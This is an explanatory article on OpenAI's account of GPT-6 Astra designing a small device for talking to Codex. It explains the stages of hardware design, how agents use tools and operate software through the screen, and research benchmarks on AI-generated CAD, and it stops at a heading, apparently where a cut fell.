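# OpenAI's AI-designed gadget of November 2026, from casing to firmware

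## What has to be designed before an electronic gadget works?

On 3 November 2026 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, reported in *Accelerating engineering for the physical world* that its model GPT-6 Astra, released that September, had designed a small electronic device for talking to Codex, the company's coding agent. A coding agent is a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) that writes software by working through many steps by itself, using software tools and reading their results. OpenAI wanted to see whether the model could create a device without anyone editing the design directly, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI用GPT-6 Astra从头设计硬件* (2026), a Chinese news report on OpenAI's post.

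OpenAI notes that engineers designing an electronic gadget have to combine mechanical design, electronics, software and manufacturing requirements, using specialised tools. Most companies split the work among several specialists. An imagined gadget, a palm-sized box with one button, can illustrate what they do. Its owner holds the button down, asks a question aloud and hears an answer. The box contains a microphone, a speaker, a small light, a rechargeable battery, a USB socket for charging and a chip with a Wi-Fi radio.

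### From requirements to production

A product manager usually starts by writing a requirements document, and its useful requirements are the ones with numbers. Suppose the gadget must run for eight hours between charges and draws 100 milliamps on average. It then needs 8 × 100 = 800 milliamp-hours of charge, and a careful engineer would choose a cell of about 1,000 milliamp-hours to leave a margin. A common flat lithium cell of that capacity measures roughly 5 by 34 by 50 millimetres, so the battery-life requirement rules out a coin-sized gadget before anyone has drawn a design.

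An industrial designer settles the appearance, first in sketches and in foam or 3D-printed mock-ups that people can hold, then in a digital model of the outer surface with notes on colour and material. The mechanical engineer who takes over that model has to make it into a casing, which is the outer shell of a device together with the inner structure that holds its parts in place. In the voice gadget, that means posts for the screws, a ledge for the circuit board, a cradle for the battery and a sealed path from the speaker to the holes in the shell. (Without the seal, sound leaks back inside and reaches the microphone as an echo.)

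The engineer uses computer-aided design (CAD) software to define the exact shape of the parts and how they fit together. The output is a file for each part, an assembly file that positions the parts relative to one another, and drawings for the factory. The drawings give each important dimension a tolerance, which is how far a made part may deviate from its nominal size. A lid with a nominal length of 60 mm and a tolerance of ±0.1 mm may measure anything from 59.9 to 60.1 mm.

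Meanwhile, an electrical engineer chooses the components and records them in a bill of materials, which lists each part's order number and quantity. The most important choice is the microcontroller, a complete small computer on one chip, with metal pins that connect it to everything else. This choice affects which other parts are needed. For example, many microcontrollers run at 3.3 volts, but a lithium cell falls from about 4.2 volts when full to about 3 when nearly empty, so the engineer adds a regulator to hold the supply steady.

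The same engineer then draws the schematic, a diagram that shows which component pins connect to which, but not where the components physically sit. In the voice gadget, one line might join the microphone's data pin to pin 4 of the microcontroller. The drawing program can export the connections as a plain list and check them for obvious errors, such as a power pin with nothing attached.

The next step is to design the printed circuit board (PCB), which carries the electronic components and the copper tracks joining them. A layout engineer decides where the components sit (placement) and draws the tracks between them (routing). Some components can only go in certain places. The USB socket has to reach the edge, the microphone has to sit behind its hole in the casing, and the antenna needs to stay clear of metal, including the battery. Two tracks on the same layer of copper cannot cross without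 making a short circuit, so most boards have two or more layers, with small plated holes to carry a track from one to another.

Before the layout goes to the board factory, the software runs a design rule check, an automatic test that a PCB layout obeys set limits, such as the minimum gap between tracks. The limits depend on what the factory can reliably make. The check does not test whether the circuit itself is correct, so if the schematic joins the microphone to the wrong pin, the layout will reproduce the mistake and still pass. The layout engineer produces a set of fabrication files, with an image of each copper layer, a list of holes to drill and the position of every component.

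At this point the gadget could be built, but pressing the button would do nothing without firmware, the software stored in a device that controls its chips directly. An embedded software engineer writes the source code, and a program called a compiler turns it into a binary file that the engineer loads into the microcontroller's memory. In our gadget the firmware detects button presses, collects perhaps 16,000 sound samples a second while the owner speaks, sends them over Wi-Fi and plays the audio it receives back. The engineer works from an interface designer's chart of what the owner should see and hear at each moment. For example, the light might pulse while the gadget is listening and turn red when it has lost its network connection.

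All these files then go to whoever will build the first prototypes, often a contract manufacturer (a company that builds devices to another company's design). The builder makes a handful of units, and a test engineer measures their battery life, heat, radio range and sound, and lists the faults. Each specialist then corrects the relevant files, and someone builds the gadget again. When the faults are few enough, a manufacturing engineer prepares the moulds, test equipment and assembly instructions for production, and the factory starts making units for sale.

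### How one change spreads

The design stages overlap and repeat several times, because a decision in one file often requires changes in another.

For example, testers may find eight hours of battery life too short, and the product manager may ask for sixteen. A flat cell with the same outline and twice the capacity is about twice as thick, 10 mm instead of 5. Either the casing becomes 5 mm thicker or the battery moves from under the board to beside it, which leaves less room for the board and forces a new layout. Charging also takes twice as long unless the electrical engineer raises the charging current, which may require a different charging chip.

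Moving a connector can cause as much trouble. If the layout engineer slides the USB socket 4 mm along the edge of the board, the mechanical engineer has to move the opening in the casing to match. If a screw post is in the way, the post and its screw hole in the board have to move too, and the layout engineer may then have to reroute tracks around the new hole.

The most troublesome changes are the small ones. A layout engineer routing the board might see that the microphone's data track would have to go around several others to reach pin 4 of the microcontroller, whereas pin 17 is right beside it. On many chips either pin will work, and the swap takes a minute and makes the board simpler. But the firmware's source code contains the number 4, and if nobody changes it to 17, the code still compiles without errors and the gadget records silence.

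No automatic check from the earlier stages would catch that fault. The schematic check, the design rule check and the compiler each examine one kind of file, and here every file is fine by itself. Specialists catch such faults by telling one another about changes and reviewing them together. An agent that works on all the files could in principle carry a change through all of them itself. Designing a whole device is therefore a more revealing test of a model than designing a casing or a board alone.

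### How a language model does design work

A language model is a large neural network, a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values, which its developers set by training it on a great deal of text. Its basic function is to continue a text. Michael Bolin, an engineer at OpenAI, describes how this works in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026). Software first converts the prompt, the model's input text, into tokens, which are whole numbers that each stand for an entry in the model's vocabulary. The model produces new tokens one after another, and the software turns them back into text. Many current models also accept images.

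Much of a gadget exists as text before it is built. Firmware source code is text, and so are the schematic and board files of KiCad, a free program for electronics design. An engineer can also define a casing by writing a script of dimensions and operations instead of drawing it with a mouse.

A model that writes such a file needs tools to check whether the file is any good. In the loop Bolin describes, the model's output may contain a tool call, which is a request to run a command or another program. The surrounding software runs it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message to the user instead of another tool call. Codex gives its model tools for running commands on the computer, updating a plan and searching the web, and users can add their own.

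Suppose an engineer asks an agent to design the voice gadget's battery cradle. The model writes a CAD script and makes a tool call to run it in the CAD program. The program stops with an error because the script rounds an edge with a radius larger than the wall's thickness. The error message goes into the prompt, and the model tries again with a smaller radius. This time the script finishes, so the next tool call renders an image, which shows the cradle blocking the opening for the USB socket. The model moves the cradle a few millimetres and makes another call to render the result.

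Bolin points out that an agent can make hundreds of tool calls before it hands control back to the user, and that the prompt grows with each call because it includes the conversation history. A model can handle only a limited number of tokens at once, which is called its context window. When a conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces the history with a shorter list of items. This matters when designing a gadget because a decision about a pin on the first day can break firmware written on the fourth. A sensible precaution is to keep such decisions in a file that the agent can reopen.

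Some engineering programs are not easy to run from a script. A model can instead operate them through the screen, much as a person does with a mouse and keyboard. This is called computer use. In the cycle described in OpenAI's developer guide, *Computer use*, the developer's program sends the model a task, and the model returns a list of actions. The program carries them out in order and sends back a picture of the updated screen, and the cycle repeats until the model returns no more actions. Each action is very small. In an example from *Computer use tool*, the equivalent guide from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, the model receives a picture of a desktop and returns a left click at a point 512 pixels across and 742 down, followed by a request for a new screenshot.

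Laying out a board this way takes many clicks, and OpenAI presents Astra as able to do it. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) listed the company's examples, including a PCB layout in KiCad and an animated car transmission in the 3D programs FreeCAD and Blender. Axios added that it remained to be seen how well the model would manage such advanced tasks in the real world. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, ranks the model as the state of the art on computer use. Developers usually back such rankings with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A high score is evidence that a model can handle the software, but whether its design will work once a factory has built it is a separate question that costs more to answer.

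### Why mistakes cost more in hardware

Trying again is easy as long as the fault shows up on a computer. A compiler error delays the work by seconds, and a cradle in the wrong place means making another image. Even after a gadget has gone on sale, its maker can often fix the firmware with an update.

A firmware update can't change the copper tracks on a circuit board. If a prototype's board joins the wrong pins, an engineer may be able to rescue that unit by cutting the track with a knife and soldering a thin wire in its place, but the next batch still needs corrected files, new boards, new assembly and another round of tests. Casings get harder to change as production approaches, because the mould for a plastic part is typically a block of metal that a toolmaker has already cut to shape.

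The design of OpenAI's device took less than a week, according to IT之家's *OpenAI展示员工“副业”硬件成果* (2026), another Chinese report on the post, and the contract manufacturer then delivered a small batch of prototypes in less than a month. If those times are typical, an agent that makes a mistake visible only in the finished object could wait several times longer to try again than it spent on the whole design.

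Christian Keil argues in *Superhuman Hardware Design Is The Easy Part* (2026), an essay published by the investment firm a16z, that something gets lost between the digital design and the physical object. Keil's first drone caught fire in July and hit a neighbour's roof in August, and Keil downloaded a flight simulator only after that. One hobbyist's story proves little, but professional engineers work hard to simulate first. They look for collisions between parts in CAD, simulate the circuit and print a trial casing before they pay for a build. An agent can run many of these checks too, but they cover only what somebody thought to include. For example, a CAD assembly with no collisions can still leave an assembly worker no room for a screwdriver.

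## What did OpenAI's model design, and what did people do?

OpenAI's device is real, unlike the imaginary one-button voice gadget, and a contract manufacturer has built a small batch. 凤凰网 gives the fullest retelling of OpenAI's post, covering the design one discipline at a time. IT之家 gives a shorter account with the same figures.

Two OpenAI team members made the device as a side project, in their spare time according to IT之家. 凤凰网's headline has a prototype appearing within a week, but according to the article itself, the design took a week and the prototypes followed in less than a month.

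OpenAI's purpose was to test how well Astra handles long jobs that mix text with images and involve operating other programs.

### What Astra had shown at its launch

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, two months before it described the device. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, quotes the company's pitch: "Anything you can do on a computer, Astra can do for you. Fast." Williams thought the 3D modelling stood out among the launch videos.

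The launch example closest to the later device was the PCB layout in KiCad. iPhone in Canada's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Introduces Human-Level Computer Control* (2026) describes Astra starting from a schematic, so the components and connections had already been chosen. For the November device, Astra also had to choose the components, fit the board into a casing and write the firmware. A factory then built the device.

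OpenAI's launch figures may help explain why the longer job is so much harder. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary computer programs, and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and about 75 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If designing a device took ten independent tasks of that difficulty in a row, and Astra had one try at each, its chance of getting all ten right would be 0.726 to the tenth power, or about 4%.

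In real design work, an agent can notice a mistake and try again, which the sum leaves out. But the sum does show that a working device depends on something catching the errors. The design software's automatic checks, Astra looking at its own renderings, or the two team members could have caught them. How much credit the model deserves depends a lot on which of these did.

### What the model designed

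凤凰网 reports that OpenAI used GPT-6 from the first step, which was deciding what the device needed to do. Neither news account lists the requirements, so it's unclear whether they included numerical targets such as battery life or maximum size.

Astra then developed the device's appearance, drawing on an earlier OpenAI product and on games and toys, and designed the casing. It selected the electronic components and designed their placement and connections on the PCB to fit the space inside the casing. It also designed the user interface. Finally, it generated the firmware and the software that connects the device to Codex.

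Codex can't run on the device because its language model needs far more computing power than a small gadget has. So the integration is presumably the software that carries messages between the two. It's unclear from the accounts whether those messages travel over Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or a cable.

The two accounts are just as vague about what the user does. 凤凰网 uses the verb 对话 for talking to Codex, which Chinese writers use for both typed and spoken conversations. So the device may have a microphone and a speaker, like the imaginary gadget, or keys and a screen. Neither account specifies which, and neither mentions a battery.

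The kind of gadget matters for judging the design, since some are much easier to design than others. Unlike a box with three buttons and a USB cable, a battery-powered voice device needs an antenna, a charging circuit and a sealed path for sound, and all three have to fit in the same few cubic centimetres.

### The keypad that Astra used as a reference

The earlier product was Codex Micro, a small keypad that OpenAI launched on 15 July 2026 with Work Louder, a company known for customisable mechanical keyboards. Forlini (2026) describes it as a square keyboard with a 12-key pad, a joystick and neon lights, made as a one-off for programmers who use Codex. It cost $230 and sold out within 12 hours, and one later appeared on eBay for $1,850.

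The keypad sits beside a normal keyboard. According to OpenAI's product page (2026), some keys light up to show whether an agent is thinking, running, waiting or done. Other keys accept or reject what an agent proposes, start a new chat or let the user talk while holding the key down. Flicking the joystick starts a common job such as debugging an error. A dial, also mentioned in Axios' *OpenAI launches a keypad for AI agents* (2026), sets how much reasoning the model should do. The keypad connects to a Mac or Windows computer by Bluetooth or USB-C.

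By the time OpenAI described Astra's device, the company already had a physical keypad for controlling Codex, with lights, a push-to-talk key and a connection to the software. 凤凰网 mentions "drawing on" the keypad only under appearance, which suggests that Astra borrowed its style. Photographs would have given Astra ideas about shape and colour, but with the CAD files, schematic and firmware it could also have reused working solutions, making it much easier to connect a second device to Codex. The accounts don't say which of these Astra had, or whether the two team members picked the references or Astra found them.

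The model had references to work from, although 凤凰网 used the phrase "from scratch" in its headline. Industrial designers routinely collect pictures of other products, and OpenAI would naturally want a new gadget to resemble its last one.

### Not the Jony Ive device

OpenAI is also developing a consumer product with Jony Ive, the former Apple designer, that is easy to confuse with Astra's device. The company paid $6.5 billion for Ive's firm, io Products, and turned its team into the OpenAI hardware group, which now has more than 400 employees, according to Fortune (2026).

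OpenAI has not shown that product. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) cites a Bloomberg report, based on people familiar with the matter, of a screenless smart speaker that would act as a new kind of home computer. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s First Hardware Is a Keyboard, Not a Companion* says the speaker reportedly won't ship before 2027. Apple has sued OpenAI, alleging that the company used stolen trade secrets to speed up its hardware work, and OpenAI denies it.

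The keypad, Codex Micro, caused the same confusion. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s first hardware is a macro pad for Codex coders* (2026) told readers that it was not the mysterious gadget they were waiting for. DesignWanted considered it closer to a limited-edition collaboration "with borrowed manufacturing" than to a serious entry into industrial design.

OpenAI calls Astra's gadget a test device. Two people made it in their spare time, and neither news account mentions a plan to sell it. It is for talking to a coding agent, whereas the Ive product is for the home.

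The side project may share staff with the group that grew out of Ive's firm. 凤凰网 credits the device to OpenAI's hardware team, which Fortune describes as that group. Neither account gives the names or jobs of the two people behind the project. Whether they are experienced product engineers affects how to read the result. An experienced engineer can see from a rendering that the battery has no room to swell, or ask about the antenna before it appears in the model's output, while a beginner would have to rely on what the model produced.

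### How independent was the model?

OpenAI's condition was that nobody should edit the design directly, which is narrower than requiring the AI to design the gadget independently. 凤凰网 says OpenAI wanted to test this condition, and it mentions no exception when describing the finished device, which suggests that the two team members kept to it.

The word "directly" matters because it excludes changes that people told Astra to make. Suppose the opening for a USB socket is 4 mm too far to the right. If a team member opens the CAD file and moves it, that is a direct edit. If they type "move the USB opening 4 mm to the left" and Astra changes the file, it isn't, even though they made the same design decision.

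With enough instructions like that, the model mostly does a draughtsman's job. At the other extreme, someone could ask on Monday for a device that communicates with Codex and collect the finished files on Friday. Both would satisfy OpenAI's condition, but the second would be much more impressive.

Both news accounts describe the two team members as completing the design with Astra's help, which sounds like people using a tool. The same accounts also credit Astra with the individual parts. The two descriptions are compatible, but the first counters the idea that the model worked alone.

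An agent can need a lot of direction to design hardware, judging by one outside builder's experience. jessfraz, who works at Zoo, the maker of the modelling language KCL, designs home hardware with Codex and KiCad. Because "review the schematic" leaves a lot out, jessfraz gives the agent a goal document of roughly three pages, with instructions to read the manufacturer's datasheet for each chosen part and check how the part is wired. The document also covers the copper pads under each part, what happens at power-on, assembly, and how to find faults later. Even with these instructions, jessfraz kept reminding Codex to check whether parts were in stock.

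Someone could follow that whole routine without touching a design file, and OpenAI's condition would still hold. But the three pages are full of engineering knowledge. They tell the agent which mistakes to look for, which is often the hard part of a review.

"Less than a week" doesn't settle the matter either, because it measures elapsed time, not hours worked. A side project of that length could take 36 hours of work, nearly a full working week for one engineer, if the two team members each put in three hours on six evenings. It could also take only four hours, if they each spent 20 minutes an evening.

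Staff at the manufacturer may have edited the design, even if nobody at OpenAI did. Before building a batch, contract manufacturers commonly check the files for anything they can't make, then either ask the customer for changes or make small ones themselves. OpenAI admits that Astra did not always allow for the manufacturer's limits, so someone may well have had to sort out details before the prototypes were made.

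The table shows who did each part of the work, according to 凤凰网 and IT之家. Its rows cover setting the goal, prompting, choosing, giving feedback, editing, reviewing and building.

| Done by the model | Done by people | Not disclosed in either account |
|---|---|---|
| Worked out what the device needed to do | Set the goal of making a device without direct human edits | Who thought of a device for Codex, and how much the request specified |
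| Worked on the design from the prompts | Ran Astra, as two team members with a side project | The wording, number and detail of the prompts |
| Chose the electronic components | No choices reported | Whether Astra offered several designs, and who picked one |
| No self-correction reported | No feedback reported | Whether people pointed out faults or asked for particular changes |
| Produced the appearance, casing, PCB, interface, firmware and Codex connection | Made no direct edits, on the natural reading of OpenAI's aim | Whether the manufacturer's staff changed any files |
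| No reviewing reported | Judged that the design needs several more rounds of review before production | Who checked the files before the order went out, and what they checked |
| Nothing physical | Built a small batch, at a contract manufacturer | How many units there were, and how many worked |

The files in the left-hand column are impressive even though everything in the right-hand column is unknown. A few years ago, a team would have needed people who could produce them. The table can't show whether Astra also supplied the judgement or whether that came from two people working with it.

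### The missing details

Neither 凤凰网 nor IT之家 reports the prompts, the design files, the cost, the number of failed attempts, a component list or any tests of the finished device.

The prompts are the most serious omission. A complete log of them would show who noticed each problem and who proposed each solution, which would largely settle how independently the model worked. Without that log, "no direct edits" is compatible with almost any amount of human steering.

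With the design files, other engineers could judge the work themselves by opening the board in KiCad, running the design rule check and looking for mistakes the check misses. The preview image on OpenAI's page is a technical drawing of a prototype casing, but engineers can learn little from it about whether the screws reach their posts, and nothing about the circuit.

A component list would show how hard the electrical design was. Many small gadgets use a ready-made module, a small board with the microcontroller, its memory and a tested antenna already on it. Using one avoids the most delicate part of the layout. That's often sensible, and Astra would deserve credit for choosing it, but the result would be weaker evidence that the model can design a difficult board.

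The number of failed attempts matters because the public sees only the device that OpenAI chose to describe. If Astra produced a buildable design one time in five, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A company that tried ten times would very probably have a device to show, but its customers would still see four in five attempts fail. OpenAI may well have succeeded the first time, but one success doesn't show whether the model is reliable or the team tried many times.

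Other Astra demonstrations have come with a little more information. Williams describes how Thijs Simonian, an OpenAI employee, gave the model a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge. It took five iterations to get a good result. A similar count for the device would help, particularly if it separated the attempts Astra rejected from those people rejected.

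The model probably accounted for a modest share of the cost. OpenAI's page for business users lists Astra's starting prices as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. If the agent made 2,000 tool calls, averaging 100,000 prompt tokens and 1,000 new tokens each, it would use 200 million input tokens for $2,000 and 2 million output tokens for $100. These usage figures are invented and the estimate ignores any discounts, but even ten times the usage would cost about $21,000.

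The larger unknown costs are the two people's wages and the factory's bill. OpenAI hasn't said how many hours they worked, and a rush order for a few units can be expensive. Without those numbers, nobody can say whether the project was cheaper than hiring a design firm. The accounts also don't include a comparison with how long the same two people would have taken without Astra.

The news accounts describe what the device is for and report that prototypes exist, but they don't establish whether it works. They don't give the number of units that started up the first time, how long one ran without crashing or whether anybody other than its makers has used it. They also don't cover what happened after the prototypes arrived. If the first units had a fault and Astra rewrote the firmware to work around it, that would be a success for the model, but if an engineer repaired the hardware by hand,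 the condition about direct edits would have held only until the prototypes arrived.

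## How does a language model design a casing?

凤凰网 describes the mechanical design of OpenAI's device in one sentence, and neither news account explains how Astra drew the casing. But researchers have published extensively on the available methods, and one group has tested Astra itself.

### From text to a solid

A language model can design a casing by writing a list of operations as text. A CAD kernel, the part of CAD software that does the geometry, then calculates a solid with exact dimensions from that list.

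Most parts need only a few kinds of operation. The designer draws a flat outline, called a sketch, and extrudes it, which means pulling it straight up into a block. Cutting removes one block's volume from another. An open box, for example, is a large block with a smaller one cut out of it. Rounding takes off the sharp edges.

In parametric CAD, the designer gives dimensions names and writes other dimensions as formulas that use them. Suppose a circuit board measures 60 by 40 mm and needs 0.5 mm of clearance on each side, inside walls 2 mm thick. In pseudocode, the shell might look like this:

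```
board_x = 60                    # all lengths in mm
board_y = 40
gap     = 0.5                   # clearance on each side
wall    = 2

cavity_x = board_x + 2*gap      # 61
cavity_y = board_y + 2*gap      # 41
shell_x  = cavity_x + 2*wall    # 65
shell_y  = cavity_y + 2*wall    # 45

shell  = extrude(rectangle(shell_x, shell_y), 20)
cavity = extrude(rectangle(cavity_x, cavity_y), 18)
shell  = cut(shell, move_up(cavity, wall))
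shell  = round(shell, outer upright edges, radius = 3)
```

The result is a 65 by 45 mm box, open at the top. It still needs posts to hold the board, an opening for the USB socket and a hole for the microphone, with positions measured from the centre of the box:

```
post_x = board_x/2 - 4          # 26
post_y = board_y/2 - 4          # 16

for each of the four points (±post_x, ±post_y):
    add a post 6 wide and 5 tall, standing on the floor
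    cut a screw hole 2 wide and 4 deep into its top

cut a 10 by 4 opening in the right-hand wall, level with the USB socket
cut a hole 1 wide through the floor at (15, 10), under the microphone
```

If the board grows to 62 mm, the designer or the model changes the first line and runs the script again.

| Length in mm | 60 mm board | 62 mm board |
|---|---|---|
| Cavity | 61 | 63 |
| Shell | 65 | 67 |
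| Centre to each post, lengthwise | 26 | 27 |
| Centre to outside of the USB wall | 32.5 | 33.5 |
| Centre to microphone hole, lengthwise | 15 | 15 |

The last row may be a mistake. If the layout engineer added the extra 2 mm at the left-hand end of the board, the microphone is still 15 mm from the right-hand edge, which is now 31 mm from the centre. That would put the microphone 16 mm from the centre, while its hole is at 15 mm. The hole is only 1 mm wide, so it would miss the microphone. A safer script would read the microphone's position from the board file instead of storing a copy of the number.

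### Exact surfaces and triangles

The kernel stores the finished shape as a boundary representation, which *Text-to-CAD Evaluation with CADTests* (Mallis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes as a record of the faces, edges and vertices that bound a solid, and of which of them are adjacent. A screw hole in the shell has a cylindrical wall with a radius of exactly 1 mm, which any program that opens the file can read.

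A triangle mesh approximates the same surface with many small flat triangles, which is fine for a video game and for most 3D printing. But the screw hole becomes a ring of narrow facets with no radius to change, so an engineer who wants a wider hole has to move dozens of points or rebuild it. Machining from a mesh is also awkward, because the software that plans the cutting has to recognize the facets as a round hole.

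After Astra's launch, people showed off 3D models that only have to look right. Keil lists a steam train, a walk-through house and a San Francisco landmark. Keil also reports that when hardware engineers tried to get engineering-grade CAD out of the leading AI models, they found that the models weren't quite ready on their own.

### Writing a script or using the screen

A model can produce a boundary representation by writing a script, as in the shell example, or by operating CAD software through screenshots and clicks. OpenAI hasn't disclosed which method Astra used for the casing.

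Scripts suit language models. CadQuery, a free CAD library for the programming language Python, is a popular choice for research, and *Text-to-CadQuery* (2025) points out that large models can often write it without special training because they already know Python. A script also places a hole at exactly 15 mm, whereas a model using a CAD program's on-screen interface has to find the right box and type the number.

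Selecting geometry is the awkward part of a CAD script. A person who wants to round an edge clicks on it, but a script has to describe it, and "all upright edges" would include the edges of the cavity as well as the outside corners. *Towards High-Fidelity CAD Generation via LLM-Driven Program Generation* (2026) extends CadQuery so that a script can select geometry by a plain-language description, such as all the circular holes on a surface.

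A model that works through the screen has the same functions and view as a human engineer. It also leaves a normal project file, with every sketch and cut in its history, so a colleague can reopen any step and change it. But models have been bad at this so far. *CADWorld* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 200 tasks in the free program FreeCAD, with a limit of 100 steps per task. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, completed 17.5%, and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 completed 16%. A human expert completed 87%, using about 27 actions per task compared with GPT-5.4's 105. Weaker models often got stuck clicking the same spot. Even turning the view requires holding Shift, pressing the right mouse button, dragging and letting go in the right order.

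Both leading models in that test are older than Astra, so Astra may do much better. No model completed either of the two tasks involving technical drawings. Factories need such drawings, so that failure is worth retesting.

CADWorld also tested the models on 50 of the tasks using only the command line. The two leaders, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, did about as well as before, completing eight and seven tasks. MiniMax M3 and Qwen 3.6, which had completed none through the screen, completed six and three. But in 142 of the 350 attempts across all seven models, the saved project had the wrong internal structure, which CADWorld counts as a failure. Typically, the script had built a shape without the editable steps behind it. That would matter to a mechanical engineer who works in FreeCAD, though it might not to a team that is happy to edit the script itself.

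*ComAct* (2026) has the model write short programs that send commands to professional CAD software through COM, a Windows system that lets one program control another. The model avoids clicking through the interface, and the work stays inside the CAD software. FreeCAD's Python interface offers something similar, as long as the script creates sketches and extrusions in FreeCAD instead of importing a finished shape.

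### Checking the shape

A script that runs without errors has produced some shape, and an agent then needs to find out whether it's the right one.

The kernel can test whether the shape is a valid solid. *MUSE* (Dong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 106 furniture-like and household designs, requires each part to be watertight, meaning that its surface has no gaps, and manifold, meaning roughly that each edge joins exactly two faces. The part's surfaces also must not pass through one another. These tests catch a rounding operation that folds a surface through itself, but they don't catch a missing USB opening, because a shell without one is still a valid solid.

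Counting the solids also helps, because a screw post that starts 0.1 mm above the floor will be a separate solid from the shell. Mallis and colleagues describe a model that made this kind of mistake when it tried to join two parts. A test showed that they were still separate solids, so the model moved them until they overlapped.

The software checks for collisions by calculating whether two parts occupy the same space. This would catch a post running into the battery, if the model included the battery. It wouldn't catch a board that fits in its final position but can't be put there. Suppose the USB socket sticks out 2 mm past the edge of the 60 mm board, into its opening in the wall. Nothing collides in the final position, but the board and socket together are 62 mm long and the cavity is 61 mm, so an assembly worker can't lower the board in flat. The MUSE paper acknowledges that its checks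 don't cover whether parts can be put together in any order.

Wall thickness is easy to get wrong even in a simple shell. The script above specifies 2 mm walls, but it rounds the outside corners to a radius of 3 mm and leaves the inside corners sharp, so the plastic at each corner is only about 1.6 mm thick. Rounding the inside corners to a radius of 1 mm restores the 2 mm thickness but shrinks the gap between the shell and the tip of the board's corner to 0.3 mm. A thickness check finds the thin corner, but whether 2 mm is strong enough, or suits the factory's mould, depends on the material and the manufacturer.

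The agent can also render the part from several sides and look at the pictures. This helps it notice a missing opening or posts placed on the outside of the box. Small or internal features barely show, so it is likely to miss a gap that is 0.3 mm instead of 0.5 mm, or a screw hole that is too shallow.

Mallis and colleagues compared several kinds of feedback on 200 design tasks, scoring a design as correct only if it passed every test of its requirements. On the detailed prompts, which give exact dimensions, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got 48% right when it could run its code and read the errors. Adding pictures of the design from four sides raised that to 48.5%, or one more correct design. The researchers didn't pursue pictures further because pictures use so many tokens. A newer model may get more out of them.

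Tests written for the particular design worked better. A test for the shell might measure the distance between its inner walls and report a failure if it isn't the board's length plus 1 mm. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 58% of the detailed tasks right with error messages alone, and 62.5% when it also wrote such tests and printed measurements along the way. (The same model had written the benchmark's tests, which may have helped its score.)

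To measure the gaps in such tests, the researchers made deliberately faulty versions of the designs. After several rounds of improvement, the test suites for the detailed prompts still missed about a fifth of the faulty versions they hadn't been run on before.

These checks could all miss the microphone hole that is 1 mm out of place. The shell is valid, nothing collides, the walls are thick enough and the hole appears in the picture. A test would catch the error only if it took the microphone's true position from the board file.

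### How models learn CAD

Companies have plenty of finished parts but rarely publish the steps that produced them, so researchers often have to make their own training data. In *Zero-to-CAD* (2026), an agent wrote about a million CAD programs without using any real designs. A language model first invented short descriptions of parts, such as a flat bracket with four holes, and the agent then wrote a program for each. The agent was instructed not to simplify the code when it hit an error, which is a sensible precaution because an agent that simplified every difficult part would fill the training set with plain blocks.

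Training can also reward the model for the shape it produces. *Ortho2CAD* (2026) does this for drawings that come with a finished solid but no program. The model writes several programs for each drawing, the kernel runs them, and the software scores each result against the finished solid. Training then makes the above-average programs more likely and the below-average ones less likely.

The usual score is overlap, which is the volume two shapes share divided by the volume they fill together. In *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025), this kind of training raised it from about 0 to 0.35, where 1 would be a perfect match. But overlap is a bad guide to whether a casing works. The shell contains roughly 13,500 cubic millimetres of plastic and the USB opening removes only 80, so a copy without the opening would score about 0.994. Leaving out the microphone hole would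 lower the score by about 0.0001.

This may help explain why specialised models' high scores haven't carried over to practical requests. According to *BenchCAD* (2026), small models trained on CAD reach an overlap of about 92% on simple sketch-and-extrude parts. But when Mallis and colleagues tested Text2CAD, a specialised model of this type, it got 2.5% of the detailed tasks right, far behind the general-purpose models. They blame its training data, which paired machine-written prompts with a narrow range of shapes.

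Other projects teach a model to correct itself. The model in *IterCAD* (2026) repeatedly inspects its part and decides whether to revise it or stop. After each operation, *TOOLCAD* (2026) returns warnings from the CAD software and a list of the objects that exist in the design, so the agent doesn't have to rely on its record of what it meant to build. Some faults come from an incomplete request. Someone might ask for the shell without giving the height of the USB socket, and a model that guesses the height may put the opening in the wrong place. *Clarify Before You Draw* (2026) therefore has an agent look for gaps in the description and fill them before it writes any code.

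### How well Astra does

Dong and colleagues' *MUSE* gives the most direct evidence on Astra. Each model received a written specification and wrote a CadQuery program for an object with one or more parts. Astra's programs ran for 105 of the 106 designs and produced valid geometry for 95, but only 61 designs (58%) passed every check. The checks included whether the right parts were there, whether they connected correctly and whether the object looked fit for its purpose, which another AI model judged from drawings.

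That is still a large improvement over the much older GPT-4o, which succeeded on two designs, compared with 37 for GPT-5.5. It also matches Anthropic's experience. *Claude can design electronic prototypes from start to finish* (2026) reports that the company's models of a little over a year ago struggled to design components that fit together.

The 58% could be too low as a guide to the casing of OpenAI's device, because the models had one pass at each design, whereas an agent with a week can run checks and fix errors. It could also be too high, because the specification listed the parts, how they should join and how much clearance they needed. For the device, Astra or the two team members had to make those decisions. The researchers also didn't build any of the 106 designs.

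Most of Astra's invalid shapes had surfaces that ran through one another. Its clearances, where the software could measure them, were off by an average of 0.33 mm. The example board has 1 mm of total play in each direction, so an error of that size would leave it slightly tight or slightly loose, but would ruin a lid designed to snap shut with 0.2 mm of clearance.

Most models in the benchmark tended to make fewer holes than the design called for, and GPT-5.5 sometimes made holes that were the right width but too shallow. If a screw hole in a casing is too shallow, the screw bottoms out before it clamps the board. Models can also get orientation wrong. In Dong and colleagues' *CADWorld*, one model drew a convincing seven-sided figure but turned it to the wrong angle.

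### Looks and comfort

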